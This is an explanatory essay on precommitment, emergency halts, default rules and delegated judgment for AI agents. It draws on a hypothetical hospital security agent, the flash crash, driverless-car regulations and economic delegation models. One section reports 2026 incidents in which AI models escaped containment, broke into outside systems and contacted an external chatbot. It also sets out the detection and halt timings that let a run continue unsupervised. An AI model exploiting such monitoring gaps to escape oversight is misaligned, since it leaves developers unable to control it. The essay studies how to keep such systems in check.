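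The choice is much harder when the later self is thinking clearly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. Afraid that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask, because his values have changed, though his judgment is still sound. His wife must either break the promise she made to him when he was young or refuse what he wants now.

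The hospital agent could look at why the administrator has changed her mind. If she says "don't" because she has just woken up and the word "monitors" frightens her, that is the kind of reaction she bound herself against. If she says that four patients arrived on ward six at midnight and can't safely go without monitoring, her plan didn't account for that. She might well want the agent to listen to such facts, but she should say so when she makes the commitment, because otherwise the agent will decide for itself which of her objections to respect.

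It is harder to say that retaliation after a nuclear attack carries out anyone's intention. The leader intended to retaliate if attacked, but formed that intention only to prevent an attack. Once the attack has happened, a retaliatory strike would follow the plan but could no longer achieve its purpose.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

A commitment to stop requires less foresight than a commitment to act. Whoever makes it only has to know how to recognise that something is wrong and how to keep things from getting worse while people work out the right response. Financial exchanges have used trading halts this way for decades. One of the shortest came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

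Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to a large sale on a day when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. When other firms' programs began rapidly trading the contracts with each other, volume rose, so the investment firm's program sold faster. CME, which runs the Chicago exchange where the contracts trade, disputed that this sale caused the crash.

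Falling prices then triggered investors' stop-loss orders. A typical stop-loss order becomes an order to sell at the best available price once a share falls to the price the investor chose. Normally the two prices would be close, but many buyers had withdrawn, and some of the only offers left were one-cent placeholders that dealers never expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for a cent. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later estimated that the fall triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour.

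The exchange in Chicago had a safeguard against this kind of cascade. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, explains that the safeguard takes effect when stop-loss orders are about to push the price outside a set range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute any. The safeguard took effect at 2:45:28 p.m. and lasted five seconds.

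By then the firm had sold about 35,000 of its contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the futures price began to recover. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, so the end of that sale can't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though a single event can't show how much of the recovery would have happened anyway.

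The pause applied only to the futures, and many of the most absurd share trades came after the futures had begun to recover. In their final report, the regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. An investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss, because a 50% drop fell short of the 60% threshold.

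Trading firms' programs can submit new orders during a five-second pause, but a person can't work out in that time why a market is collapsing. A longer halt gives people time to think. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

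A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit, and prices reached it within minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

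### Halts at AI developers

AI developers now use halts for much the same reason, because their models can act faster than employees can check them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

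Under a rule in the same document, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams don't have to understand what the model is doing before they stop it, which is sensible when understanding it might take days.

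On 20 September, another model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams broke it by about two hours. A rule that tells people to stop a machine is only a standing instruction, and they may be slow to follow it.

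OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume only after confirming its repairs and running more adversarial tests, in which people or models try to break the safeguards. The pause was hardly a precommitment, because the company could have changed these conditions at any time, although announcing the conditions made it more embarrassing to restart early.

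OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that followed, including a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system also stops the output if it fails itself, so that a model can't keep running unsupervised. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that the halt no longer depends on each researcher writing a stop function into their own program. The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

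The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic check triggers the stop. In September, nearly all of the delay came before that point. If detection again took 15 minutes and the teams used their full half-hour, the model would have about 46 minutes to act, of which the halt would take about half a minute. OpenAI has also set jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which could save much more time than a faster halt.

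OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Employees would then have to justify continuing a run, whereas an alarm system makes them justify stopping it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legal "speed limits" on AI systems that help to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which employees may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed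 limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow longer over time.

It is hard to know whether two weeks is enough. OpenAI needed 11 days in September to investigate and repair a known gap in one environment, and looking for unknown faults in a new model could easily take longer.

Kydland and Prescott's argument helps to explain why Amodei wants a law as well. A company may sincerely plan to wait, but when the new model arrives, its closest competitor may be only a few months behind. Each week of waiting then shrinks its lead, so skipping the wait just this once may look like the best choice. According to Parekh, Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company remains free to make that choice. A legally required wait would remove that choice and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping theirs. But a company might avoid the law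 by building a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "significantly more capable" than the last.

### Escape clauses

The main objection to precommitment is that it holds people to a decision in cases they never imagined. The selling program in the flash crash kept selling at its 9% target because it had no instruction to stop if the market collapsed. The American launch instructions could have started a war with a country that had done nothing. A standing instruction can have the same faults, but someone who notices them in time can revoke it.

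The usual remedy is an escape clause, which lists in advance the conditions that release a person from the commitment. Michael Bordo and Kydland argued in 1995 that the gold standard had worked this way. Governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed rate, but people understood that a government might suspend the promise in a major war and restore it afterwards. Britain suspended it in 1797, during the wars with France, and returned to the old rate in 1821. The suspension did little damage to Britain's reputation because the war was obvious and few people would suspect a government of starting one to avoid paying out gold.

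An escape clause is more dangerous if an opponent can trigger it. Suppose refusing to pay a ransom normally does 10 units of harm, but 60 in the one attack in ten that puts patients' lives at risk, for an average of 15. The administrator adds an exception that lets her pay when lives are at risk, which reduces the harm in those attacks to 4. The exception also makes the hospital a slightly more attractive target, so suppose attacks become more frequent in proportion to the share in which she pays.

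| Policy | Attacks per year | Average harm per attack | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Never pay | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Pay only when lives are at risk | 0.14 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| The same exception, after criminals put lives at risk in half of attacks | 0.3 | 7 | 2.1 |

The exception to the policy against paying is an improvement as long as criminals don't respond to it. Once they learn to attack intensive care units first, the policy with this exception is worse than having no policy against paying, and it gives them a reason to endanger patients.

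AI developers' commitments have a similar weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable protections. But in a clause added in 2025 and quoted by AI News, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since one company's restraint may achieve little if a competitor has already released something just as dangerous. However, if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all the others to loosen their commitments.

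It also matters who decides that an escape clause applies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who would gain most from an exception therefore have a large say in granting it. The administrator could avoid this problem by giving the decision to somebody else, for example by allowing her deputy to cancel the shutdown if the two of them agree on a fact that the plan left out. But she has only 60 seconds to act, and the deputy probably wouldn't answer the phone in time.

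### When stopping does harm

A halt is useful only if the situation stays tolerable while people think. In the earlier arithmetic for the hospital, a considered answer from the administrator raised the expected value of the decision from 2.8 to 6. Suppose the agent could freeze the whole situation for the 20 minutes she needs, but the freeze did h units of harm per minute. It would be worthwhile only if

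6 − 20h > 2.8

so h would have to be below 0.16. Pausing a training run usually passes this test, because the immediate loss is mostly money and time. Amodei doesn't think the same is true of stopping AI development altogether. He argues that it would deny people great benefits and might allow authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Sometimes there is no safe way to stop. A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit, and a missile keeps coming while the defence system is paused. In the ransomware attack, cutting the network halts the software but also takes down the monitors, so the agent can't use it as a neutral way to gain time.

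The agent has a better option against the intruder who is raising the limits on the infusion pumps. The hospital could lock the limits for half an hour whenever anyone changes them on two wards in quick succession. This would work even though nobody had foreseen that attack. The lock should also restore the last limits a pharmacist approved, or it would preserve the intruder's changes. The pumps would have to keep running, because some patients depend on them to keep up their blood pressure and could die within minutes without the drug. Nurses could still adjust a dose by hand at the bedside.

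## Default rules: what happens when nothing was said

A lock on the pump limits helps only if somebody installed it before the attack. Suppose nobody did, and the intruder is raising the limits one ward after another while the administrator is asleep. Neither her standing instruction nor any precommitment mentions pumps, so the agent's default rule determines what it does in the next minute.

An agent can't avoid having a default rule. If it does nothing while the limits keep rising, it helps the intruder. Its developers may never have discussed the case, but the software will still do something when it arises, even if it only waits for input. Similarly, an electric door lock must either open or stay shut when the power fails. A fire exit needs a lock that opens, while a drug store may need one that stays shut.

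### Copying the majority or making people speak up

Contract law has a well-developed theory of defaults because people constantly leave things out of contracts and courts have to fill the gaps. Courts were usually advised to supply the term most parties would have chosen, known as a "majoritarian" default. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts sometimes do better to choose a "penalty default", a term that at least one party would not want, so that this party speaks up beforehand. According to *Contract Law*, a survey of the field, the difference is that lawmakers expect most parties to keep a majoritarian default but expect a penalty default to prompt them to replace it.

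American sales law treats a missing price differently from a missing quantity. If a buyer and seller forget to name a price, a court can fill in a reasonable one. If they forget the quantity, the court generally won't enforce the contract, as though they had agreed to sell nothing. Hardly anyone wants a contract for nothing, but the rule gives the parties a reason to write down the quantity, which they can do much more easily than a court can work it out later.

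A penalty default can also draw out information that one side would rather withhold. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle longer as a result. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, on its view of the facts, he couldn't have known that the mill would be idle. Ayres and Gertner point out that, under this rule, a customer with a lot at stake has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care and charge more. The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no true penalty defaults and that rules like this one are what most parties want. Even if he is right about courts, the designer of an AI agent can still build a penalty default into the agent.

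Suppose a supplier sells its security agent to 100 hospitals. If 70 of them would want it to cut the network during a ransomware attack, a majoritarian default cuts the network. The other 30 can change the setting, but if only half of them notice it, 15 hospitals end up with an agent that will do the opposite of what they want. This is a realistic worry. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that when an American company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from less than half to 86%, although employees were as free to choose as before. So an administrator who leaves a default unchanged may agree with it, or may never have looked at it.

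Under a penalty default, the agent might refuse to start its first night shift until the administrator has told it what to do about ransomware. All 100 hospitals would then have to answer. Some would click through without thinking, but the supplier could at least ask them when they had time to think.

The timing of the penalty matters. An agent that did nothing during an attack because it had no instructions would also give administrators a strong reason to write some. But an administrator who hadn't heard of the rule couldn't respond to it, and the harm would fall on patients who had no say. If the agent refuses to start, the hospital loses an afternoon, and the delay falls on the person who can fix the problem.

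The supplier can't ask about everything, so it needs majoritarian defaults for the rest. Ayres and Gertner distinguish untailored defaults, which are the same for everyone, from tailored ones, which are meant to match what the particular parties would have wanted. A hospital agent could tailor its default to the number of patients on monitors that night, but the more it tailors, the more it relies on its own judgment.

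### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Carmakers have had to specify a default of this kind to the second. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate within a lane on motorway-like roads, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. The rules have been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to them. If the car needs the driver back, this happens:

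1. The car issues a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switches off whatever the driver was watching on its screens.
2. It goes on driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent, with a vibration if it is moving.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
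5. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach. It then stays there until somebody drives it away.

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver and another 163 metres while braking, more than half a kilometre in total. When the car knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example because its motorway exit is coming up, the regulation requires it to ask early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The decision window therefore has to cover both the wait for an answer and the time the fallback takes. If the hospital agent has 60 seconds and cutting the network takes 15, it can wait only 45 seconds for the administrator.

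Ten seconds won't be enough for everyone. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. But the car also checks in advance whether the driver could respond. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. A hospital could easily copy this by having the agent check each evening that the administrator's phone is on and that she answers it.

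The car may sometimes act before the ten seconds are up. After a severe failure, such as the loss of its brakes, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it performs an "emergency manoeuvre" without waiting for the driver, braking as hard as it can or swerving. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that the car couldn't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, that covers a stationary obstacle less than about 130 metres ahead, which the car would reach within 3.6 seconds. The car may also put off a driver's attempt to switch the system off until the danger has passed, so the default works like a precommitment for those few seconds.

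Newer rules extend this approach to cars with nobody at the wheel. UN News (2026) reported in June that governments had adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, will become binding unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle security company, a car whose user doesn't respond to a request must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

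Regulators are still arguing about what that condition should be. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from an engineering standards body, notes that manufacturers needn't report a car that reaches the condition but stops somewhere unsafe, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. A British working paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises the possibility of new requirements for cars when expected remote help doesn't arrive. Both gaps had already caused trouble in San Francisco.

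### The car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it set off again to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to roughly seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

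Cruise told the US road safety regulator in a recall report the following month that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for the law firm that Cruise had hired to review the incident. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without finding out more.

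Pulling over is a reasonable default after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The mistake was to apply it without being sure enough that this collision was minor. Suppose a blocked lane does 1 unit of harm on average, and pulling over with somebody trapped underneath does 10,000. The car should then stay put unless it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. A car that was tracking a pedestrian just before a crash and can't find her afterwards should be far less confident than that.

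Cruise recalled 950 cars and fixed the fault by changing their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. But staying still isn't always the safer default, as a competitor discovered two years later.

### The cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

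Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That number overstates the problem, because not all the stops involved dark signals and some cars were probably stuck in traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the default worked most of the time.

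The failures still mattered to emergency services. San Francisco told the commission of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A queue like this can build up suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, a car rarely waits long. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. The power cut led hundreds of cars to send the same question at once, so replies slowed when the cars needed them most. An engineer who had measured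 reply times on ordinary days would have concluded that asking was quick and safe.

The default also had no time limit. Regulation 157 requires a car that gets no response for long enough to do something else, whereas the Waymo cars kept waiting. A time limit would have needed a good fallback, since a car that is unsure about a junction shouldn't drive into it just because two minutes have passed. It could perhaps have turned off into a quieter street. Waiting at a junction is cautious for one car, but dozens of cars waiting there can block an ambulance.

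Waymo's main remedy was to remove the need for cars to ask. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo director told ABC7 News in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, a person answers once for the whole fleet. The company has also added an internal alert for surges in requests. This should help in the next power cut, although an earthquake or a failed phone network could produce many questions of a different kind.

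### What AI developers tell their models

Users of a general-purpose model have said nothing about most of the situations it meets, so its developer has to supply defaults. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the December 2025 version, an assistant given an unclear request should usually make a reasonable attempt and state its assumptions, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm. For longer tasks, it should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out which sub-tasks it may take on, what side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. The scope also includes a shutdown timer, so that the work stops unless somebody renews it. The assistant should prefer methods that are easy to reverse.

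Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for a way to ask somebody, or make its choices "clear and reversible", and do other work in the meantime. Anthropic wants it to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude also shouldn't take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked".

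Most of these defaults are majoritarian, meaning they follow what most people would want. Someone who asks a model to tidy a folder of documents would probably want it to archive the old drafts rather than delete them, and to tell them it had. OpenAI's shutdown timer is closer to a penalty default, because a user who wants the work to continue has to come back and say so.

Both companies' advice fits office work and programming well, because stopping a task halfway usually does little damage there. The advice to pause before a destructive action is meant for cases where the agent itself would cause the damage. In the hospital, the intruder is causing it and can continue while the agent pauses. Anthropic recognises the general point, warning in its constitution that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

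### Reversible by whose standards?

Economists have a good argument for preferring reversible actions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one option can't be undone and better information may arrive later, keeping the other options open has a value of its own. For example, if a developer paves over a valley today, a discovery next year about what lived there can't change the decision.

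A default rule against irreversible actions is harder to apply than it looks. In the replies to Christiano's post on alignment, Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it shouldn't do anything irreversible and high-impact until it understood people's values better. Dai asked how it could recognise such actions without already knowing those values. He argued that no action is literally reversible, because nobody can undo all its consequences, and that people call an action reversible when they can undo its effect on the things they care about.

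If the hospital's agent permanently deletes a duplicate log file, the loss doesn't matter. If it disconnects a ward for ten minutes, an engineer can restore every cable and setting, but a patient could die during the outage. An agent that judged reversibility by the state of the computers would get both cases wrong.

Dai also thought the rule would work only if the agent had little uncertainty left about the person's values. The best reply is that the agent needs only to recognise losses that would be grave and permanent on any view the administrator might plausibly hold. Whether she cares most about the records or about keeping patients on their monitors, she would count both a death and the loss of the only copy of the records as irreversible. The agent can rule out many actions on that basis, but it can't rank those that remain, for example when one puts the records at risk and another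 leaves a ward unmonitored.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli tried in 2020 to get by with even less knowledge of what people value. They gave an agent a set of extra goals and penalised it for any action *a* that changed how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty(*a*) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing) |

Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking the action. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer achieve goals that involve the vase, so it receives a penalty even if no one has told it that vases matter. In small simulated worlds, the penalty prevented many damaging side effects even when the extra goals were randomly generated.

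However, the formula compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing carries no penalty. It penalises any change in what the agent can do afterwards, whether a gain or a loss. If the hospital agent cuts the network and saves the records, it can do far more than if it had stood by, so the penalty is large. A method like this would suit an agent that tidies folders, but it would push the hospital agent towards letting the ransomware spread.

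### When doing nothing can't be undone

Leaving a network up during a ransomware attack is less reversible than disconnecting it, even though it looks more cautious. A network can be reconnected, but nobody can restore the encrypted files without a working backup or the criminals' key.

The numbers from the off-switch game show how much this can matter. They put cutting the network at 2.8 on average, assuming that nobody would correct a mistake. Suppose instead that the administrator answers after 20 minutes and reconnects the network if the alert was false, which reduces the harm of a false alarm from 8 to 2. Cutting is then worth

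0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2

This is close to the 6 that a perfect, immediate answer would be worth. If the agent leaves the network up, the same late answer is useless in a real attack, because the files are already gone.

The benefit depends on how quickly the hospital can reconnect. If it took two days, as at the University of New Mexico, a false alarm might do the full 8 units of harm. The administrator can find out by timing a reconnection on a quiet Sunday. The figure of 2 also includes the chance that a patient's heart stops unnoticed in the first 20 minutes, and she can't reverse that. The rule "prefer the reversible action" doesn't settle the choice by itself, because a patient could die under either option. The rule does favour less drastic versions of the same act, such as disconnecting only the infected wards and sounding the alarm at their nurses' stations.

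The rule gives a clearer answer for the infusion pumps. The agent could disconnect the one server the intruder is using and warn the nurses to check every dose. The pumps would keep running, and an engineer could reconnect the server the next morning. If the agent does nothing, a patient may get a fatal overdose.

But on a strict reading of the rule about staying in scope, the agent shouldn't touch the pump server, because the administrator's instruction covers only ransomware. Anthropic's test is more permissive, because she almost certainly wouldn't prohibit the action if asked. The supplier could have settled the matter during installation by refusing to start the agent until she said how it should handle an attack her instructions didn't cover. She might have told it to disconnect as little as possible and wake her, or to use its judgment, in which case it would need to know how far that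 permission went.

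## Delegated judgment: deciding in the principal's place

Telling the agent to use its judgment would let it act against the intruder at the infusion pumps, even though the administrator never mentioned pumps. It would also let the agent do many other things she never mentioned. Economists have studied how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more about the situation than she does but wants something slightly different.

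### How much freedom to give

Suppose when the agent disconnects a ward, it must set a timer to reconnect it. The best setting, θ, depends on the attack and is equally likely to be anything from zero to one hour. The agent can work out θ at the time, while the administrator is asleep. But its training has made it too wary of infected machines, so it prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The administrator's loss is the square of the timer's error in hours, so one error of 20 minutes is as bad as four of ten minutes.

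This is a version of economist Bengt Holmström's 1984 model, which *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) uses as its benchmark. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only choose which actions to permit.

Take a bias of 0.2, or 12 minutes. If the administrator fixes the timer in advance, her best choice is 30 minutes, and her average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. If she gives the agent full discretion, it always sets the timer 12 minutes too long, so she loses b², or 0.040. She could also let it choose any setting up to 1 − b, or 48 minutes. The agent then gets its way when θ is below 36 minutes and otherwise chooses 48. Her average loss is

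0.6 × 0.2² + ∫ (0.8 − θ)² dθ, with θ running from 0.6 to 1, ≈ 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029

The cap helps because it takes effect only when the right setting is between 36 and 60 minutes, and 48 is the middle of that range.

| Agent's bias | Timer fixed at 30 minutes | Full discretion | Discretion up to the best cap | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 54 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 48 minutes |
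| 24 minutes | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 36 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 30 minutes |

Discretion within a limit can therefore beat both a fixed rule and full discretion. With a bias of 24 minutes, an unrestricted agent does about twice as much harm as the fixed timer, but the same agent with a cap is slightly better than the timer. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies the problem more generally and finds that letting the agent choose freely within an interval is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

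A cap isn't always the best limit, though. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example that can easily be adapted to the timer. Suppose the right setting is either 24 or 54 minutes, with equal probability, and the agent wants six minutes more than the right setting. If the administrator permits only those two settings, the agent picks the right one every time, because the other is further from what it wants. No cap can do this. Even the best cap, 54 minutes, lets the agent choose 30 when it should choose 24.

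An agent may also misread the situation. If its estimates of θ are right on average but have variance σ², and it acts on them directly, full discretion loses b² + σ². With a bias of 12 minutes and a typical error of 15 minutes, the loss is 0.04 + 0.0625, or about 0.10, which is worse than the fixed timer. Even an unbiased agent does worse than the timer if its typical error is 18 minutes, because it loses 0.09. If the agent knew how unreliable its estimates were, it would stay closer to 30 minutes and could at least match the timer.

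All these figures assume that the administrator knows how often each setting would be right, but a hospital that has had one attack in ten years doesn't know that. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what she should permit to limit her worst-case loss. If the bias is at most half an hour, no fixed set of permitted actions beats full discretion, and she can do better only by setting the limits partly at random. The best scheme always permits one low default setting and always forbids the settings just above it. It may also permit a range of higher settings, whose limits she draws at random. The agent then departs from the default only when the case for a long disconnection is strong. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias is 30 minutes, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when it is 12 minutes, which would hardly justify randomizing the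 agent's permissions.

The administrator would presumably rather remove the bias than work around it, but she may not be able to. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations using commercial models inherit value judgements from the vendor that no prompt can fully undo. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after training meant to instil values such as safety and honesty, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A hospital that cannot remove the bias can still limit what the agent may do.

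### Trusting an agent with every decision

In Holmström's model, the principal knows exactly how biased the agent is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its principal has to decide whether to delegate while unsure what the agent believes and what it values.

They begin with an agent that shares her values. Earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues had established when she should be willing to hand such an agent any decision whatsoever. She must "totally trust" it, which means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

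E[X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. If she learned that the agent expected a shutdown to save at least 100 files, she would have to expect at least 100 too, and likewise for anything else the agent might have a view on.

When values may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the requirement is close to perfect alignment. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would do so after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values.

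This is demanding because any disagreement, however small, would change some possible decision. Suppose the agent is 90% sure an attack is real, but the administrator would put the chance at 80%. A shutdown is worth +1 if the attack is real and −6 if it isn't. The agent values the shutdown at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and goes ahead, while the administrator would value it at 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and refuse. An agent with authority over everything may sooner or later face such a choice.

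But if the administrator delegates only decisions about the billing office's computers, where a false alarm never does more than 3 units of harm, the disagreement makes no difference because she and the agent would both shut the computers down. She can therefore sensibly delegate a limited set of decisions to an agent she wouldn't trust with all of them.

Whether a principal should let an agent decide for her depends on how much she gains from its knowledge and how much she loses because its values differ from hers. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her values, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob values all the payoffs either 4 higher or 3 lower than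 she does, with equal probability. His choices are therefore worth only about 1.92 to her, so she should keep the decision even though he knows more than she does.

Delegation becomes more worthwhile if the agent has greater "reach", meaning that it can take up opportunities the principal can't. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and judgment, but Bob has access to two extra boxes that always pay. Delegating to him is then worthwhile even if he charges a modest fee. At three in the morning, the hospital agent has this kind of advantage, because it can act within 60 seconds and the administrator can't. It only needs to do better than whatever would happen without it, such as leaving the network up, even if it decides less well than she would after 20 minutes' thought. But greater reach can also do more harm, because an agent that can disconnect any machine in the hospital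 can make mistakes that a simple cut-off switch can't.

### What agency law lets an agent do unasked

Courts have long had to decide when human agents went too far in filling gaps in their instructions. Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law, an agent may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly told it to do. It may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them when it decides how to act. If the agent knows that she means something unusual by an instruction, it must follow that meaning. Otherwise, it must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would.

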